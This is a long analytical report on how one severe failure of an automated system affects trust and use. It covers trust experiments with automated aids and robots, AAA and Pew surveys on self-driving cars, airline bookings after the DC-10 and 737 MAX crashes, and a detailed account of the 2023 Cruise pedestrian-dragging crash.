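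People thought the other algorithm was more likely to fail than the other person. In a nationally representative sample, the average ratings were 4.81 and 4.30 on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect also appeared among people who worked or had trained in technology. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. When they told participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap almost disappeared. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

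These results bear only indirectly on single severe failures. In most of the stories, the first algorithm had got most of its calculations wrong, which is a widespread defect rather than a rare event. In the benefit experiments, people expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person, but every group had read about a failure, so the experiments don't show how much that news raised either expectation.

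Manoli and colleagues included the missing comparison with humans. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an AI chatbot or a human assistant that either did its job normally or deliberately installed malicious software at work. The misconduct worsened moral judgements of chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged all AIs or all humans. Only the AI's misconduct affected judgements of its whole group. It is therefore fairly well supported that blame spreads from one AI to others, but less certain that it spreads more among AIs than among humans. Both experiments measured judgements of morality rather than safety.

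Whether such generalization is a mistake depends on what the systems share. A passenger who sees one robotaxi drive into roadworks has good reason to distrust the rest of its fleet, but less reason to distrust a rival's cars, unless both companies use similar methods. Longoni and colleagues' evidence suggests that a rival could limit the damage by explaining how its system differs.

### Imagined and real accidents

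Many of these participants judged events they knew had not happened. Longoni and colleagues adapted some of their stories from real news articles, but their participants, like the others, had nothing at stake in their answers. Slovic's survey also relied on people's predictions of how their trust would change, not on measurements before and after an event. Awad and colleagues reviewed research on hypothetical questions and found mixed results. Where answers did differ from real life, they differed mostly in how people said they would act, not in how they judged others. The blame studies are therefore a somewhat better guide to reactions to a real crash than people's statements about whether they would ride in a robotaxi or apply for a benefit.

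News of a real accident also includes details that a short vignette leaves out, such as photographs, a victim's family and the company's response. People discuss the accident with others and hear politicians and commentators talk about it. These influences could make their reactions stronger or weaker than those measured by the questionnaires.

Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition to both the existing plant and new ones had grown, but only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones. The survey measured attitudes to nuclear power rather than trust in its managers. Chernobyl was also far away, in the Soviet Union, and people would find it harder to dismiss a fatal robotaxi crash in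 their own city as another country's problem.

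## Laboratory experiments on trust and reliance after an error

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can observe directly whether people keep using a system after seeing it fail, as well as ask how much they trust it. John Lee and Neville Moray ran an influential early experiment in 1992, using a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including 10 for training, and rated their trust after each one. A pump failed to respond correctly on trials 26 and 40.

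According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell steeply after each fault. It did not recover immediately when the pump worked again. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effect of a fault was spread over several trials. To reflect this, trust after each trial in Lee and Moray's model depends partly on trust after the previous one, as well as on the plant's output and any fault.

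Lower trust did not always lead people to take over. In later work, Lee and Moray found that operators left the plant on automatic when they trusted the automation more than their own skill, and ran it by hand when they trusted themselves more. Two people who lose the same amount of trust after a fault may therefore act differently if one is more confident in their own skill.

### How much trust one error costs

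Yang and colleagues measured the loss of trust in more detail. They showed 75 people a long series of pictures and then gave them 40 memory tests. In each test, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

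| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

When the person's own answers were the same, wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice. Some of this trust asymmetry is reasonable, as it was for estimates of crash risk. If an aid is right 80% of the time, a correct estimate of its reliability should fall four times as much after an error as it rises after a success. At 90%, it should fall nine times as much. The participants' asymmetry was fairly mild by that standard, though the comparison is rough because a trust rating is not an estimate of reliability. Participants also adjusted their trust by similar amounts whichever aid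 they had, which a careful estimator would not do.

Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they ignored it and stayed right. This effect of the outcome is harder to justify, because the aid made the same kind of error in both cases. Part of the gap may arise because people who followed the advice already trusted the aid more, and so had more trust to lose. But if the outcome itself matters, a driver who catches a driver-assistance system's mistake in time may forgive it too easily. A near miss would do much less than a crash to make the driver careful, even though both reveal the same flaw.

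Despite these uneven reactions, trust still followed reliability over the whole session. After the last test, average trust was 57 in the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 in the 80% aid and 82 in the 90% aid. People had many chances to correct an overreaction to any one error, which they would not have had if they had stopped using the aid.

### Checking after a failure

A failure can also make people better supervisors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe two feedback loops. In the positive loop, good advice raises trust, so people check the advice less, and less still if nothing goes wrong. An error sets off the negative loop, in which trust falls and people check more.

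They tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could look up the data needed to verify each diagnosis. The students had learned to find faults without the aid, and the researchers had warned them that it was not perfect. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone received one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

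The early error sharply reduced trust, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it. Even then, trust remained lower than among students who had not seen an early error, because those students' trust had grown in the meantime. The second error reduced trust less than the first.

In the groups that received 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the early error checked the aid more thoroughly throughout the session, even as their trust recovered. They looked up 97.4% of the necessary data on average, compared with 92.0% for the others. Across all four groups, only 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early error accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the fall in trust was useful because it made students less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong again.

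People who check more do not always pay more attention. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to reject it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Systems that judge a driver's attention by where the driver is looking could miss it.

Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues also found that early failures affected decisions for longer than they affected stated trust (*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, 2021). They showed 42 students videos of an automated car approaching hazards such as a broken-down truck. In the first 10 videos, the car either handled every hazard or failed every time. It then failed in one, four or six of the next 20.

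The students' ratings soon matched the car's new accuracy, whichever videos they had seen first. Their decisions about when to take over adjusted less completely, and those who had first watched 10 failures agreed less often with what the car went on to do. The students made these decisions by answering a question while the video was paused, so they are only weak evidence of what people would do at the wheel. Still, they suggest that trust could appear restored in a survey while people continue to act more cautiously.

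### Severe and mild errors

None of these experiments separated the effect of an error's severity from the effect of any error occurring. Freel and colleagues distinguished the two with the image classifier introduced earlier, which made at most one error in 14 images. They first had 117 people rate 30 candidate errors as severe or not severe. They then assigned the 364 participants in the main experiment to 16 groups, which differed in the severity of the error, its timing (first, last, at a random point or not at all) and the setting (military or social media).

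Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.03 in the severe-error groups and 3.27 in the mild-error groups. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Severity alone explains little of the variation in trust. Freel and colleagues report an effect size of 0.04 for severity, but calculating it from their F statistic gives about 0.01, which means severity accounted for about 1% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The averages also include people whose classifier made no errors. When Freel and colleagues excluded them, severity and timing each still had a statistically significant effect, but the extra damage from a late severe error was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

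The timing result partly reflects when participants rated their trust. Everyone gave one rating, after the last image, so people who saw an early error then saw up to 13 correct labels that could restore their trust, while people who saw a late error saw none. Several participants in the social media setting described regaining trust in this way. Earlier experiments with robots gave conflicting results about timing. One that Freel and colleagues cite found that severe errors reduced trust more at the beginning of an interaction than at the end.

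All the significant differences between individual groups were in the military setting. A severe error at the end lowered trust there by 0.85 points compared with no error, and by 0.91 points compared with a mild error at the end. In the social media setting, the same severe error lowered trust by 0.55 points compared with no error, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results do not establish that the two settings differ, because each group had only about 23 people and the main analysis found no significant effect of setting.

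All the errors were false alarms, in which the classifier flagged something harmless as dangerous. In Eiser and White's questionnaire, an open false alarm at a nuclear plant had raised trust in the managers. The results probably differ because a needless evacuation is inconvenient, while a soldier who acts on a false alarm may attack an innocent person. "False alarm" is therefore too broad a category for predicting how people will react to an automated system's caution. A robotaxi that stops for a plastic bag may annoy its passenger, but a sudden stop on a freeway may cause a crash.

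Nobody in the experiment faced any danger, and one error in 14 is common enough to give people good reason to think that the classifier will make another soon. The experiment can show that severity affects trust even when the number of errors stays the same, but the size of the effect cannot be applied to an event as rare as a fatal robotaxi crash.

### People who follow a robot that has failed

Losing trust does not always stop people from using a system. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) measured both trust and use with an on-screen maze. Participants went through two rounds and chose before each whether to follow a guide robot. The robot went straight to the exit, took a long detour or stopped in the wrong place. It behaved the same way in both rounds, but participants did not know this in advance.

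In one version, participants could earn a $1 bonus that shrank to nothing if they took too long. In the other, they were told to imagine an emergency in which they would survive only if they found the exit within 60 seconds. The second-round figures in the table cover only participants who had followed the robot in the first round.

| | Bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot in the first round | 85% | 70% |
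| Followed it again after it led them well | 83% | 97% |
| Followed it again after it failed | 70% | 50% |
| Fall in reported trust after a failure | 53 points | 53 points |

The failure had about the same effect on reported trust in both versions, but it reduced use of the robot much more in the simulated emergency. There, people were 47 percentage points less likely to follow a robot that had failed than one that had led them well. In the bonus version, the gap was 13 points, which could be due to chance.

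Wagner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, interpret this as evidence that people weigh different kinds of loss differently. They say that people who distrusted the robot kept using it in the bonus version because they thought it was better than no guidance. However, the comments tabulated in the original paper suggest that curiosity was a more common reason. Of the 20 people who followed a failed robot without saying they trusted it, 12 said they were curious and only two said it did better than they would alone. The possible loss of a dollar apparently did not stop people from experimenting.

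The two versions also used different robots and instructions, so the difference in their results may not be due to danger. Still, it suggests that low-stakes experiments may underestimate how many people would stop using a system after a failure that could have hurt them.

Robinette and colleagues also conclude that the way the robot failed did not matter. Their evidence is weak because both failures had nearly the same consequences. The detour took about 90 seconds, long enough to lose the whole bonus or miss the emergency deadline. The robot that stopped in the wrong place left people at least 30 seconds from the exit when about half of the emergency time had gone. The result is compatible with Freel and colleagues' finding that people react more strongly to errors with worse consequences.

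*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a more realistic emergency, staged in a real building with artificial smoke and fire alarms. A robot first guided each of the 26 participants in an ordinary task, and it guided half of them badly. When the alarm sounded minutes later, all 26 followed the robot, including those it had guided badly.

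The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations that the researchers suggested. Participants may have known that they were safe, wanted to be polite or believed that they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. They were also mostly young university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) adds that participants may have seen the robot as an authority figure. People declined to follow the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

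Another possible explanation is that participants did not treat a mistake on an ordinary walk as evidence about evacuations. This would fit Lee and See's concept of functional specificity, in which people can distrust one function of a machine and still trust another. An emergency robot also has a sign, a purpose and an institution behind it, so a person in a smoky corridor may assume that somebody tested it for fires.

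The experiment is good evidence that people can follow a machine they have just seen fail, but weaker evidence that they would do so if their lives depended on it. Its results agree with those of the engine-monitor experiment by Parasuraman and others, but the danger was simulated in both. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) note in *Understanding Is Key* that nearly all experiments on trust and use of automation rely on simulations, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real work.

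### When improvement goes unnoticed

In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, good performance restored trust, but it does not always do so. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in an image with the help of automated recommendations. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. This group's trust fell throughout, even after the aid had stopped making mistakes, according to the researchers' university, Dalhousie.

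The researchers did not tell participants directly whether the recommendations were right. Someone who decided early that the aid was useless could ignore it and never notice it had improved. The spacecraft students, in contrast, kept looking up the data that showed the aid was right, and Yang and colleagues' participants learned after every test whether their answer was correct.

This is a small-scale version of the self-sustaining distrust that Slovic described. It shows that to regain people's trust, a system has to improve in a way they can see. But the distrust began after many errors rather than one, so the result is not evidence that a single failure can permanently destroy trust.

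### Errors by machines and by people

People who stop using an automated system usually turn to a human alternative, such as a taxi driver, a doctor or their own judgement. How much use a system loses after an error therefore depends partly on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans for the same error. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative.

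In five experiments, participants saw forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their own pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. The experiments are direct evidence that seeing a model err can lead people to make a choice that costs them money, though the mistakes were ordinary forecasting errors rather than severe failures.

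A common explanation is that people expect automation to be perfect, a belief psychologists call the perfect automation schema. Someone who holds it will treat one error as proof that the machine does not work, but will see a person's error as an ordinary lapse. If this is right, trust in machines should start higher than trust in people and fall further after an error.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction in an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays. Participants received advice that supposedly came from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect, then contained errors, then was perfect again. Participants forgave the AI system about as readily as they forgave the humans.

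The two results may be compatible because the participants faced different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between a model and a person, while participants in Rieger and colleagues' experiment dealt with only one adviser and had a chance to see it recover. People may forgive a machine when they have no alternative but still prefer a human when both are available. A period without errors may also remove a difference that existed just after the failure. Fewer people may also now expect AI to be perfect, since many have used chatbots that make obvious mistakes. In that case, algorithm aversion may be weakening for familiar kinds of AI but remaining strong for new ones.

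The available alternatives may also explain why some people in the other experiments kept relying on systems that had failed. Participants in the maze could find their own way, and about half of those whose robot had failed did so when they imagined their lives were at stake. In the smoky building, people had little time to think and may not have considered leaving the way they had come in. Lee and Moray's operators could take over a pump themselves, and whether they did depended on how well they thought they could run it.

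With some systems, people can also respond by checking more, as the spacecraft students did. A driver who loses trust in lane-keeping software can leave it on and watch the road more closely. A robotaxi passenger can't make the ride much safer by watching the road from the back seat. The same loss of trust could therefore reduce robotaxi rides but barely change the use of driver assistance.

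## Opinion surveys and usage after real failures

Participants in the experiments saw the failure themselves, but most people only hear about real crashes. Surveys can show whether this news changes what people say about the technology. AAA, the American motoring organization, has asked drivers about self-driving cars every year since 2016. The table shows how many said they would be afraid to ride in one.

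| Fieldwork | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | – | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 5–8, 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| Early 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| January 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| January 13–17, 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| January 11–16, 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| January 9–13, 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

The clearest reaction to a crash came in spring 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fear of self-driving cars rose by 10 points between December and April. AAA telephoned 1,014 people for the April poll, which had a margin of error of 4 points (*Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths*, Claims Journal, 2018). If the December poll was about as precise, chance alone would rarely produce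 a difference of more than 6 points.

The Uber crash probably caused part of the rise in fear, but how much is uncertain. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) attributed the change to several high-profile incidents. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, so the survey results could change substantially without a fatal crash. The December figure may have been unusually low.

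Whatever caused the rise, it lasted. Fear still stood at 71% in early 2019, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*.

### Before and after the Cruise crash

AAA changed its survey method between 2019 and 2022, so the fall in the share of people afraid of self-driving cars, from 71% to 55%, does not show that fear faded. Puma (2023), in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*, warns against comparing newer results with those from before 2021, while AAA Oregon/Idaho (2023) puts the cutoff at 2020. Most people now answer online, where they may find it easier to choose "unsure" than by telephone. The share who were unsure rose from 7% in April 2018 to about 30% in January 2022. The later figure is the 85% who were either afraid or unsure, as reported in AutoVision News' *AAA Study Finds Consumer Skepticism Toward Autonomous Driving Features Justified*, minus the 55% who were afraid.

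The share who were afraid then rose 13 points in a year, to 68% in January 2023, nine months before the Cruise crash. Over the same year, the share who were unsure fell by about 7 points and the share who would trust the car fell by about 6.

AAA suggested that the cause was several crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver assistance. If so, failures of driver assistance made people more afraid of self-driving cars. This is plausible because many people confused the two. In the same survey, 22% expected systems with names such as Autopilot to drive without supervision, and nearly one in ten thought they could already buy a car that would drive while they slept. But AAA did not test this explanation, and an annual survey cannot show which month's news affected the answers.

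AAA's next survey began about three months after the Cruise crash. Carey, in *AAA*, reported that 66% of drivers were afraid, 2 points fewer than the year before. Given both surveys' margins of error, the true change could range from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 4. The results therefore rule out a national reaction as large as the one in 2018, unless it had faded by January, but a small reaction remains possible.

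The question was also poorly suited to detecting further damage to trust, because only 9% of drivers would have trusted a self-driving car before the Cruise crash. Someone already afraid could become much more afraid without changing their answer. Still, Cruise lost its permits without any visible rise in national fear, and the larger rise a year earlier did not stop robotaxi companies from operating.

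Fear of self-driving vehicles fell again, to 61%, in January 2025 (*Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, F&I and Showroom, 2025). The 7-point fall since 2023 is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) adds that 53% of drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. In October 2026, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported signs that attitudes were improving further, but that was before California barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

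### Driver assistance gains trust

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, AAA's research charity, runs a separate survey that distinguishes between levels of automation. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* covers about 2,000 drivers a year, surveyed in July or August. The drivers watched a video explaining the levels, then rated how much they would trust each one to help avoid a crash.

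Trust in Level 2 driver assistance rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with fully automated robotaxis, buses and private cars also fell, but comfort with fully automated trains rose. People had therefore not simply become more wary of all automation.

Trust in driver assistance rose even though NHTSA was investigating fatal Autopilot crashes for much of this time. People may blame the driver, as participants often did in Awad and colleagues' stories about shared control. They may also be more familiar with the technology, since most newer cars can now steer and control their speed at the same time. Drivers who use such a system every day may also see an Autopilot crash as a problem specific to Tesla. The survey can't separate these explanations.

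The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety attributes the low trust in higher levels of automation to news coverage of robotaxis that passed stopped school buses or drove through active police scenes. It did not test whether people who had seen more of this coverage trusted the cars less. If the explanation is right, repeated minor incidents may matter as much as one severe failure. The question about robotaxis also described a Level 5 car that could drive anywhere, which nobody has ridden in, whereas Waymo's cars are Level 4.

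A smaller group of 316 drivers answered at both the start and the end of the period. At first, 107 of them said they would be most comfortable owning a Level 4 or 5 car. About five years later, 80 did, while the number who preferred Level 2 rose from 76 to 100. Age may explain part of the shift, because these drivers had grown older and drivers over 60 tend to prefer Level 2. The full yearly samples showed no significant fall in the preference for Level 4 or 5.

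### People who have ridden in a driverless car

The low opinion in these surveys comes almost entirely from people who have never used the service. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Among the few who had ridden in one, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else.

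A larger survey of 8,567 adults, conducted in February and March 2026, found a similar gap. Batur and Pendyala report the results in *America meets the self-driving car*, published by a transport research centre at the University of Texas. About 7% of respondents had ridden in an automated vehicle. Of these, 72% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had never ridden in one.

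Riding may reassure people, but the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders could also appear if riding changed nobody's mind. In that case, the figures would mean that about 20% of comfortable adults had tried a ride, compared with about 3% of the rest. This is plausible, since people who expect to feel safe have more reason to book a robotaxi.

Riders also differ from other people in ways that may affect comfort. About 18% of adults with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3% of those with some college education or an associate degree. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden, and adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those aged 65 or over. Higher earners were also more likely to have ridden. Researchers could adjust for these differences, but they would find it harder to adjust for enthusiasm for new technology that people already had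 before their first ride.

A fairer test would be to survey volunteers before and after offering a random half of them free rides. If riding makes people more comfortable, a company's regular passengers may react less to a crash than the public does, because they can weigh the news against many uneventful trips.

Familiarity would not settle every concern, though. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were just as likely as others to want a way to take manual control and a say for communities in how AI is used in transport.

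Unease can also be high in countries that have not had a severe failure themselves. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains* found that Britons were the most wary of the eight populations surveyed, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars, although the Uber and Cruise crashes both happened in the United States.

### Growth despite unease

Waymo grew quickly while most Americans said they would be uncomfortable in its cars. By the end of June 2026, it had driven more than a third of its total driverless miles in the previous six months.

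These facts are compatible because a robotaxi company needs only a small part of the population as customers. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed between February and May 2026 had recently used a driverless service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Most of the others could turn against the cars without the company losing any trips, though they could still press officials to restrict the service.

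Mileage is a poor measure of how customers react to a crash, because it includes driving without passengers and depends on how many cars a company has. If more people want rides than the fleet can carry, a crash that puts off some customers may only shorten the wait for the rest. The number of trips would not fall until demand dropped below what the fleet could carry.

User totals for chatbots have a similar weakness. OpenAI counts people who use ChatGPT in a week, and Google counts people who use Gemini in a month. Someone who stops asking a chatbot for medical advice after reading about a death, but still uses it to check spelling, remains an active user. A total can therefore keep rising during a public controversy even if people have stopped relying on the product for the task that went wrong.

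Surveys of general opinion about AI do not show how people respond to a severe failure. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August 2026 that the main fear was losing jobs to AI. Someone with that concern may still use a chatbot every day at work, perhaps because they fear losing their job.

### Airline passengers after a crash

Aviation offers better evidence of how people behave after a severe failure, because airlines keep detailed booking records and passengers who fear one type of aircraft can often choose another.

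In May 1979 an engine broke away from a DC-10, a wide-body jet made by McDonnell Douglas, as the plane took off from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. DC-10s then stayed out of service for 37 days, according to The Air Current.

Barnett and Lofaso (1983), in *After the Crash*, used market-share data to estimate how many passengers switched to other aircraft after a DC-10 crash. They corrected for other influences that could distort a comparison of traffic before and after the crash. They found no resistance to flying the DC-10 less than a year after the crash, but this result does not show how many people avoided it in the first months.

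*The Market Response to the Sioux City DC-10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) examined those early months more closely after a second crash, at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, using reservations from travel agencies in five states. In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight chose another aircraft. Within two months, DC-10 bookings were back to within 10% of the level expected without the crash.

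Barnett and colleagues found no sign that airlines had cut DC-10 fares relative to those on other aircraft, so lower prices do not appear to explain the recovery. Passengers may have regained their trust or stopped checking which aircraft they were booking, but it is impossible to tell which from bookings.

AAA's surveys found that fear of self-driving cars was still high in early 2019, the year after the Uber crash, while most of the passengers who avoided the DC-10 after the Sioux City crash returned within two months. This may mean that behaviour recovers faster than stated attitudes. But the DC-10 had been flying for 18 years by then, so passengers had a long record to weigh against one accident. People have much less experience of robotaxis, so a single crash could reasonably change their views more.

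The Boeing 737 MAX had two fatal crashes within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, both involving the same flight-control software. Regulators grounded it worldwide, and surveys taken before its return suggested that many passengers would avoid it. In one by Atmosphere Research, only 14% said they would definitely fly on the aircraft within six months of its return, and more than two in five said they would pay more or accept a less convenient flight to avoid it, according to Travel Market Report's *Many Consumers Don’t Want to Fly the 737 Max When it Returns*.

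Atmosphere Research did not expect so many people to follow through, and other surveys support that caution. *Fears of flying Boeing's 737 MAX won't get in way of price-conscious* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which people said they mainly considered the ticket price, followed by travel time, the number of stops and the airline. Aviation Week's *For Airline Customers, Ticket Price Still Matters More than MAX* describes a similar result from 1,510 consumers in the United States, Britain and China.

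Some travellers acted on their concern. The booking site KAYAK added a filter for aircraft models after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, and its chief executive said people made significant use of it. But someone who filters out the MAX while comparing flights may still book a flight on one if the alternative costs $200 more.

How experts respond could also affect passengers. INFORMS (2020) suggested that travellers might return if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration declared the aircraft safe and American Airlines' pilots, who had pledged not to fly it until they were confident in it, started flying it again. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, so their return is more convincing than an advertisement.

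A simple comparison of passenger numbers on the Boeing 737 MAX before and after the crashes would be a poor measure of people's fear of flying on it. Passengers could not choose the aircraft while it was grounded, and the pandemic had already sharply reduced air travel when American regulators cleared it to fly again in November 2020.

### Isolating the effect of one event

Growth can hide a loss of customers. Suppose a robotaxi service's ridership grows by 2% a week and a crash permanently drives away a tenth of its riders. If growth continues at the same rate, ridership will be above its pre-crash level six weeks later. The company could then truthfully announce record ridership while carrying 10% fewer passengers than it would have without the crash.

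A change in opinion between annual surveys may have nothing to do with the event that people remember best, because a year of other news also separates the surveys. The surveys are also too small to detect modest effects. AAA would need samples about nine times as large to distinguish a 2-point change from chance, and even then it could not separate the effect of one event from that of other news.

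More frequent surveys would help measure how a crash changes opinion. If a crash happens during a poll, researchers can compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. Questioning the same people again, as Eiser and colleagues did after Chernobyl, is better still. Repeating the survey several times over the following months would show how long any change lasts.

The best data on usage would be daily ride requests in each city, including requests the company could not meet. Researchers could compare the city where a crash happened with similar cities where the same service kept running. This would remove the effects of national growth and holidays, though it would underestimate the drop in requests if the news also put off passengers elsewhere. Records of individual customers would show whether regular riders had left or fewer new ones were signing up.

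An app that offers both robotaxis and human drivers could provide a comparison similar to the one Barnett and colleagues made of aircraft. If the share of customers who accept a robotaxi falls after a crash while prices and waiting times stay the same, fear is a likely cause. For driver assistance, the equivalent measures would be the share of miles driven with the feature on and how closely drivers watch the road. These measures work only while people can still choose whether to use the system.

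## The Cruise crash and the loss of its permits

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city, and it never restarted the service. The shutdown followed a single severe crash, but Cruise had also kept quiet about the worst part of the crash, had angered San Francisco's emergency services for months, and was expensive for its owner to run.

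### Before the crash

General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of Cruise, which began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, by the Carnegie Mellon University engineer Koopman (2024), describes dozens of complaints from the city's emergency services that robotaxis blocked roads or got in the way at emergencies. Some cars blocked a lane for minutes and others for hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

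In August 2023, after a contentious hearing, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger transport, allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid services. A week later, a Cruise car drove through a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. The crash injured the car's passenger.

The DMV then had Cruise halve its fleet. The California State Assembly calls this cut voluntary, but the DMV's only formal sanctions at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit, so Cruise had a strong reason to agree. Koopman likens the cut to probation. Even so, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on October 3, the day after the pedestrian crash, to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet.

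### Two collisions in three seconds

The most detailed account of the crash is an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and GM, and attached an engineering report by the consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He recommends assuming that both show Cruise in the best possible light, because the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

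At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived.

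The prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. She tumbled over the Nissan and fell in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Cruise car's left front wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph (7 mph according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension*, 2023) and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

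Exponent calculated that the car would have barely avoided hitting her if it had sent a brake command the instant she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. No real system reacts instantly, but the car did not send its first brake command until 0.25 seconds before the impact, which reduced its speed by only 0.5 mph. An earlier command could have made the impact less severe.

Even before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car was tracking them both, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But its software did not account for the possibility of two other road users hitting each other. Exponent says that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with the consultancy's own figures. The car had 2.9 seconds and needed about 1.2 seconds of braking to stop from those speeds, which would have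 left a computer more than a second to react.

Human drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so most would probably have hit the pedestrian too. However, the Cruise car did not show the superhuman reactions that the industry often advertises. Koopman also argues that speeding up towards someone in a crosswalk appears to break California's driving rules, which require drivers to slow down. Slowing down would have given the car more time to react.

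### Why the car moved again

Exponent says an alert human driver would not have behaved as the car did after the impact. The car's software classified the collision using object positions that its lidar, a type of laser sensor, had recorded just before the impact. The woman was lying so low and so close to the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

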